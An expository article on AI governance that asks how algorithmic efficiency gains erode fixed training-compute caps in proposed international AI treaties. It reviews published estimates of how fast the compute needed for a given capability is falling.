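# Algorithmic efficiency, fixed compute caps in AI treaties, and proposals to restrict efficiency research

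## What a cap on training compute limits, and what it leaves open

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much arithmetic a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several researchers have proposed including a cap in an international treaty to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, before people know how to do it safely. Training methods improve every year, so the same amount of arithmetic yields a more capable model. How much a fixed cap achieves therefore depends on how fast the methods improve and whether a treaty can slow that improvement.

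### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer feeds the network text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network predicts each next token, and the computer measures how far off the prediction was (the loss) and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. A large run goes through trillions of tokens. Developers call this first, general stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they adjust the network with selected examples or with rewards for good answers.

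Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts the total operations performed, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

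There is a simple way to estimate the total in advance. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its guess, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, another 4. So for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule is rough because it ignores some of the work on long texts. For networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count must include only the active ones. But the rule needs only the numbers of parameters and tokens, which a developer normally settles before the run begins.

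### Two draft treaties

Two proposals set their ban at 10^24 FLOP. One of them, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposes that states prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above this Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems between a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold would have to show that they follow safety rules. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds.

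The second draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run below that limit but above a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. States would also restrict research into better training methods.

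Both drafts are proposals by researchers, and no state has adopted either. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will did not exist.

The drafts set the same cap but count operations differently. Miotti's 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Large training runs now mostly use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, so read literally, that definition leaves most of their arithmetic uncounted. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, counts 16-bit equivalents or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The drafts also treat older models differently. On its face, Miotti's draft forbids possession of every system above the cap, and Scher and colleagues put the number of such models at between 50 and 100 by mid-2025. The MIRI draft lets people keep using these models and forbids only further training of them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

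A training run of 10^24 FLOP requires modest hardware. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars. The largest cluster that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored, 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, would take 730 days to complete the run at full speed. A thousand H100s, also at full speed, would take about twelve days.

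### Why the drafters count operations

The MIRI team would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Regulators can limit compute earlier, as a proxy for capability.

Heim and Koessler give three reasons why a cap on training compute is workable. Chips are expensive, so developers already estimate the compute a large run will need before they start. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's code or data. And compute roughly tracks capability. The evidence for this is scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between the compute used in a run and the loss of the finished model. A developer who uses less compute and changes nothing else gets a worse model.

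Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler grant that none of these correlations is perfect. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, also argues that capability depends on more than compute, and risk on more than capability. A cap designed for general-purpose models will miss most specialised biological models, which Heim and Koessler note generally take about a hundred times less compute.

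For a treaty, though, the bigger problem is the clause "and changes nothing else." The scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out, and both have changed. Heim and Koessler distinguish natural progress in algorithms from deliberate attempts to get around a threshold. That distinction seems less useful when the threshold is a ban. A dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap is equally dangerous whether or not its developer meant to evade the treaty, and a ban gives developers a new reason to reduce the compute they need.

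### A cap is stricter than a reporting threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about training above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 1047 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it.

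These are reporting thresholds, and Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, defend compute mainly for this use. Compute serves as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and tests of the model then determine what the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The treaty drafts do the opposite by attaching a ban to the crude measure and setting the threshold at a tenth of the level where European duties begin.

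The MIRI team replies that filtering models and then testing them works if the tests come soon enough, but that with superintelligence they might come too late. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concedes that a limit set too low would forgo a great deal of benefit. Someone who expects developers to notice dangerous capabilities while they can still switch the model off has much less reason to want a cap.

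Improving methods also undermine a cap more than a reporting threshold, because an outdated threshold misses some models that deserve scrutiny, while an outdated cap permits what its drafters meant to forbid. The MIRI draft reduces this problem a little by letting its technical body pause a run in the monitored band if the model shows worrying abilities. Heim and Koessler find that better methods give reasons both to lower a reporting threshold, to keep up with capability, and to raise it, to spare the growing number of small developers who reach it. The second reason matters little to drafters who are trying to prevent superintelligence.

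### Effective compute

An algorithmic efficiency gain is a change in method or data that reaches the same capability with less training compute. Researchers often express such gains as if they were extra hardware. Effective compute is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed, with the methods of some base year, to get the same result:

effective compute = C × g^t

Here C is the physical FLOP in the run, t is the number of years since the base year, and g is the yearly gain. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every year, then g is 2 and effective compute doubles every year. Erdil and Besiroglu explain the idea this way in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). A cap sets the largest legal C but does not limit g^t.

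The two drafts appeared about two years apart and set the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues take g to be about 3. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 could achieve as much as a run of 10^24 × 3^2, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP using 2023 methods, so the later cap is nine times looser. They gave this drift as one reason for choosing a cap below the compute that near-frontier models already used.

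Over longer periods, algorithmic progress and growth in physical compute have both been large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 25 due to algorithms and 300,000 due to bigger runs. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) describes a 22-billion-fold expansion in effective compute since 2014. Physical compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of that, presumably as measured in powers of ten. Ho and colleagues call this picture stylised and say that the rest of their analysis supports it only weakly. If it is anywhere near right, a cap on training compute would have stopped the larger source of growth but not the smaller one.

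The formula also oversimplifies by giving everyone the same g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) lets the gain vary with the size of the run. If a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one did with C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that size. Where f grows with C, a gain measured on the biggest runs will overstate what a developer gets under a low cap.

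The gains come from several sources. One is architecture, the layout of the network. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another is the optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each parameter at each step. Cleaner or more informative data also helps, because the network learns more from each token. Developers can also improve the balance between model size and data. By the 6 × N × D rule, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 175 billion parameters on 0.95 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion on 2.4 trillion, or one with 20 billion on 8.3 trillion. These models do not perform equally well, so a developer who finds a better ratio gets a better model from the same compute.

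Post-training is hard to limit with a cap on compute. Heim and Koessler report that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pre-training compute. That was in 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so the share is probably higher now. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, the AI Act's recitals count all compute used before deployment, and the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. None of these rules prevents much of the gain when post-training uses so little compute. A cap on training also doesn't cover methods that change no parameters, such as better prompts or letting a model work longer on each question. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

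### Who gains from better methods, with and without a cap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who benefits as training gets cheaper. They write performance as a function of the compute budget, p = f_a(b), and the budget as a function of money, b = f_h(i). Better algorithms raise f_a and cheaper chips raise f_h. They identify two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance each year. The biggest spenders therefore tend to keep their lead and to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else.

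A binding cap, one below what the leaders would otherwise use, puts an upper limit on b. The leaders can no longer increase the size of their training runs, which had been growing about fourfold a year, but f_a keeps rising and the best legal model improves with it. The performance effect therefore continues, but is weaker. The access effect barely changes, because the developers it concerns were already below the cap.

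The figures below show effective compute, with year 0 as the base year. They assume g = 3, an uncapped leader whose runs grow fourfold a year, and a smaller developer whose runs stay at 10^23 FLOP.

| Year | Leader, no cap | Leader, cap at 10^24 | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^23 |
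| 3 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, the cap has prevented a 16-fold increase in the leader's training compute, but not a 9-fold gain from more efficient algorithms. It hasn't slowed the smaller developer, which has almost reached the leader's starting point.

In reality the gap between the two would probably narrow, because the leader is already at the cap while the smaller developer can still add chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar convergence on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, and further progress makes little difference. Under a compute cap, the laggards would instead converge on a level that keeps rising. Secrecy would slow them down. Leading developers publish less about their methods than they used to, so f_a differs between developers and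 the table makes the small developer's position look better than it would be.

The access effect also weakens the lower thresholds in the drafts. The MIRI draft requires no report or approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that, at the historical rate of efficiency gains, the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor to keep the same assurance about capabilities would shrink threefold every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they propose restricting efficiency research as well as training runs.

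## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers infer the yearly gain g from roughly how much compute went into each model and how well it scores on a test. They attribute any improvement that the extra compute can't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for inputs. Any error elsewhere in the calculation also ends up in the estimate of g.

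Published values of g range from under 2 to about 60, and documents on AI policy reflect that spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. A cap loosens tenfold in a little over three years if g is 2 and in under seven months if g is 60.

### Regressions on published models

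The first estimates came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source networks and measured the least compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months (g ≈ 1.7).

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains why a single performance target is an unreliable measure. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with slightly more compute, so better methods seem to have contributed little. If the target is hard, old methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's later vision study instead fitted a statistical model and estimated that the compute needed halves every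 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, as quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

*Algorithmic progress in language models* carried the same approach over to text. Ho and his co-authors collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, along with their loss on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They began with a scaling law in which the loss L falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow:

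L = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. (The usual version adds a floor below which no model can go. The team's data couldn't locate the floor, and leaving it out barely changed the result.) They then let calendar time stretch both quantities:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates the team wanted to find. N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the scaling law, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

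The compute needed halved every 8.4 months, by the team's estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor g of about 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. This estimate is the source of the "3× a year" figure that many later papers repeat. The team tried around 90 versions of the model. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

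The 7.2-fold saving credited to the transformer (interval 3.3 to 45.7) comes from a variant of this regression with a separate term for that design. A saving of that size equals nearly two years of average progress from a single idea. A smooth g does not show steps like this one, so a treaty body that checks the average every year could miss the next step until it has happened.

The regression has some serious weaknesses, several of which are listed in the paper. Developers improved their methods and increased the size of their training runs at the same time, so the data can't cleanly separate the two effects. The regression also can't distinguish the effect of cleaner text from that of better use of the same text. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but the dataset contains no observed saving as large as 10,000-fold.

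Ho has since criticized his own work. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he notes that the regression treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also uses updated data to give a wider interval for his own result, 1.5× to 64× a year.

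Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed that objection by giving each large developer its own term in the regression. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They regressed the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y / (1 − y)) for a score y. Multiplying compute by 10 adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and a release date in the last third of the period rather than the first adds 0.69. The later date therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5. The midpoints of those two thirds are about 20 months apart, so g is about 3.4.

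The agreement with the older figure is less solid than it looks. All of the gain falls between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. When the sample is limited to the 122 models from ten major developers, the estimated gain falls from 7.5 times to about 2.2, and the data are consistent with no gain at all. Release date explains rather little compared with differences between developers, the most efficient of which gets about 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company, where models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

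Their other main result helps the case for a cap. Physical compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the best models in the data, whose training runs grew about 5,000-fold in compute. Better methods mattered far more for small models that matched what large ones could already do.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, avoids much of the statistical trouble. Entrants race to train a small language model of at most 124 million active parameters to a fixed loss, on fixed data and the same eight chips, and they publish the details of every record. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that the FLOP needed for this kind of model fell by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. Including gains from better data, and better use of it, raises the estimate to roughly 2.2×, though Gundlach infers the data part mostly from anecdotal information about how OpenAI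 trained GPT-2 in 2019. Even the 1.6× figure isn't a reliable lower bound, because entrants tune their programs to the benchmark and some of their tricks won't work on larger models.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a long way from anything a treaty would want to prevent. Benchmarks such as exams and programming tasks come closer, but models soon reach the top of each one, which leaves a series too short for measuring a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 of them together, using 1,324 results from 179 models. They assumed that

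score = σ(s × (C − H))

where C is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Many models took several of the same benchmarks, so a single fit can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4 as of March 2023 sits at 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

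To get from capability to efficiency, the team wrote

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from models that one developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

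A small error in k produces a large error in g because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives about 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives about 20×. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The headline figure therefore depends on twelve models from one company, though it appears to be based on 179.

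The paper also expresses the gain as an increase in capability. Better methods alone added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, while the best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. At 0.3 units a year, better methods would produce a gain equal to that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years without larger training runs. This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace once training runs stopped growing, which is doubtful.

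### Catch-up progress

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once a developer has first reached it. Its author, Aaron Scher, calls this catch-up progress. He distinguishes it from frontier progress, in which better methods raise the best capability anyone can get from a given amount of compute.

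Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to use scaling laws to estimate results that were never observed, such as what a developer in 2012 would have got from an enormous training run that nobody carried out. Catch-up is often faster because followers know that the goal is reachable, may have learned how the leader got there, and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation).

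Judging a cap requires both the catch-up rate and the rate of frontier progress. The catch-up rate determines how soon a legal training run can reproduce what models above the cap can already do. The MIRI draft leaves those models in use, so followers could keep learning from them after the treaty took effect. Frontier progress is the relevant rate for capabilities beyond those of the best existing model, because followers would have nobody to copy.

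Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He kept the models from 2023 to 2025 whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". He set thresholds every 5 points on the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them and fitted a line through them, whose slope is the rate of catch-up at that level. He weighted the levels by judgement, giving no weight to those from 50 points up. The weighted mean is a fall of 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, and the median is 16×.

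The slopes for individual thresholds vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports about 9× a year at 20 points, 210× at 25 and 30,000× at 45. The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also cleared 45 points, apparently with far less compute. As Scher says, methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Dropping the 45-point threshold and keeping his other weights lowers the mean from 57× to about 25×, so the median is a safer summary.

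One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher re-ran the analysis without those two models and got a mean of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic still thought that the method was unreliable because its results spanned such a wide range, and that it overstated catch-up because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks or trained on their questions.

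Another reader pointed out that some of the index's scores for older models are estimates of unknown origin. The median is still about 17× using only models from July 2024 onwards, so this probably doesn't matter much.

Choosing the model that used the least compute at each capability level also creates a bias, because a model whose compute is underestimated gets selected, while one whose compute is overestimated usually doesn't. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of around 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in the database. He corrected the ones he found, but any smaller errors of the same kind would still push the estimated rate up.

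Scher expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall 20× a year, which is less than his title suggests, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He and his main critic also forecast how little compute it would take, by September 2026, to match a DeepSeek model that had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20× fall, and the critic forecast 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13×. The two were not far apart after a long argument over method, though the critic added that this forecast would overstate true catch-up progress.

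### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts each result to a yearly rate. Its row on running costs comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price users pay to run a model on a benchmark fell 5- to 10-fold a year for a given score. The paper then looked only at open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3× a year from better methods. The gain is in running models rather than training them, so it is only a rough check.

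| Method | Source | Period | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Regression, vision | Erdil and Besiroglu | from 2012, about a decade | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Regression, loss on text | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Regression, MMLU-Pro | Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 3.4× | none given |
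| Speedrun, fixed data | Gundlach | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | none given |
| Cost of running models | *The Price of Progress* | to 2025 | 3× | none given |
| Combined benchmarks | Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Catch-up | MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around a judgement of 20× |

The estimates in the table differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Benchmark scores reflect the work that developers put into making models good at particular tasks, most of which does not show up in loss on ordinary text. The rate also varies between benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over the period on MMLU-Pro and an 11-fold gain on a set of competition mathematics problems.

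*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score to expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. The ceiling fitted on earlier models held for later ones to within 2% on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a general efficiency gain of 16× a year. A treaty drafter concerned about one capability should probably look for a rate specific to that capability.

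The measured gain also depends on whether a study follows the average model or the most efficient one. The data that Mertens and colleagues collected give a 7.5-fold gain for the average model, but the least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The more models a study includes, the more extreme its lowest compute figure will be, and some of those extremes will be errors in the compute estimates. For a ban, the main concern is still the real success that used the least compute, since a single run under the cap is enough to defeat it.

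Ho thinks most of the measured gain may come from better training data, such as filtered text and examples written by other models, rather than from new algorithms. He argues that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, look too similar in design to differ a million-fold in efficiency, as 10× a year would imply. Gundlach is less convinced. He puts the gain from data quality over roughly the same years at 2- to 4-fold, and suspects that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 with far less compute on similar text if it had known how much to use and had not repeated it so often. Under either explanation, a fixed compute cap allows more capable models over time. The source of the gain still matters for a treaty that restricts only research into algorithms, because gains from better data would remain unrestricted.

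Contamination and tuning to the test inflate the rates based on benchmarks, especially the catch-up rates. A model trained on the test questions appears to need less compute for a given capability than it really does. Ho would lower his estimate for this reason, but only slightly, because newer models also perform better on tasks that nobody trained them for.

His guess in February 2026, counting all training compute, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he said it might change from day to day. Insiders' guesses are no more precise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the forecaster Eli Lifland settles on about 6.3× in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. A central figure of 3× still seems fair for pre-training alone, but 10× is easier to defend than 3× or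 60× when counting everything a developer can do to reach a known capability with less compute.

### Two models, the same compute

A pair of models that took equal compute ought to show the gain without any regression, but clean pairs are rare. Epoch AI offers one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. (OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-20b but never those of GPT-3.)

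To convert the difference in scores into a rate, Epoch AI measured how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training, then calculated how much compute the newer model's score would have needed on that trend. This gave an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 32-fold (2^5) and about 3,100-fold (5^5) over five years.

Even this comparison has two biases, in opposite directions. OpenAI was improving its methods as it scaled up, so the trend already includes some of the progress being measured, and the true gain could be larger. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from computation that the training figure doesn't include.

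Comparing open models with equal scores, rather than equal compute, gives bigger numbers that need more careful interpretation. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, Google's Flan-UL2 used 10^23.1 FLOP and scores 16.6% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scores 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, or 50 times less. By the 6 × N × D rule, that is enough to train four billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia needed so little because it made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained and teaching what remained to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP doesn't include the larger model's training. A laboratory without such a model would have needed much more compute, so a treaty drafter can't use the 50-fold saving to estimate what someone could do from scratch under a cap.

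Scher's check on his own result has a similar limitation. He compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released about seven and a half months later. The later model scores higher on benchmarks and took about a tenth of the compute to train, a reduction of roughly 40× a year. But he tested Qwen3 in its thinking mode, where it uses so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run than the larger model.

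### Gains that training estimates miss

Most of the rates above mainly describe pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. The regression on text loss leaves out post-training. The Rosetta and MIRI estimates capture some of the effect of post-training on scores, but MIRI's compute figures generally leave out the compute it uses. Epoch AI's list of estimates includes gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques, from work in 2023, and a figure of 3× a year from Anthropic. Anthropic calls its figure informal and gives no reasoning for it.

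Reasoning models are the clearest recent example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Ho and Arden Berg, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it probably grew out of. OpenAI had trained o1 further to reason in steps, most likely adding less than 20% to the training compute. Ho and Berg fitted a curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models. From it, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times more compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain centred on 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×.

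A comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggests that roughly half of the gain came from the extra training and half from longer answers, which a training cap doesn't limit. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens in an answer by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg found no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and the models gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. They gained most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer during training.

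By the summer of 2025, post-training was making up for smaller training runs in frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis concluding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the Rosetta scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting. With the average k, achieving the same rise through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56/0.168)). This estimate combines the effects of training and longer thinking at answer time, and it carries all the uncertainty in k. Still, the two releases came about six months apart, and neither a regression on text loss nor a cap on FLOP would have detected the improvement.

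The effect of tools is harder to measure. A model that can search the web or run its own programs may solve tasks it would otherwise fail, with no change to its parameters. None of these studies isolates that effect, though the MIRI figure includes some of it. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to tasks in which the model acts through software, and he notes that hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier. Older models therefore score badly on the index partly because they had little or no such training.

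The compute used for reasoning training may not stay small. OpenAI raised it about tenfold within months when it moved from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculates that at that pace reasoning training would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. A compute cap would begin to limit this stage as well, but only if it counts post-training and not just pre-training.

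## Estimating the rate once compute is frozen

All the rates in the previous section come from years when leading developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold annually. A cap would stop that growth, so efficiency could improve more slowly than those rates suggest. Some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may come from bigger runs. Researchers also find new methods by running experiments, and with less compute they may find fewer.

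### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues' regression on text loss implied that better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which innovations account for that reduction. They first ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

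Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and newer schedules for the size of the training steps cut it by less than 5%. The largest gains, a little under 2× each, came from a better optimiser and from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. The separate gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.4, but when the team reversed all four at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. The team suggests that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so putting back one old part loses more efficiency than the new part originally added. Including other researchers' estimates for the innovations it could not test, the team reached a total gain of less than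 100×.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for text before 2017, at a series of sizes. For each design they fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the floor that no model can get below, A is a constant, and α describes how quickly the loss falls as compute C rises. The transformer's α is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067. Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on the size of the run:

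f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the gain was about 6× at a loss of 5.3 and 26× at a loss of 4.4. The four smaller changes hardly affected α, so they save about the same proportion of compute at every size the team tried.

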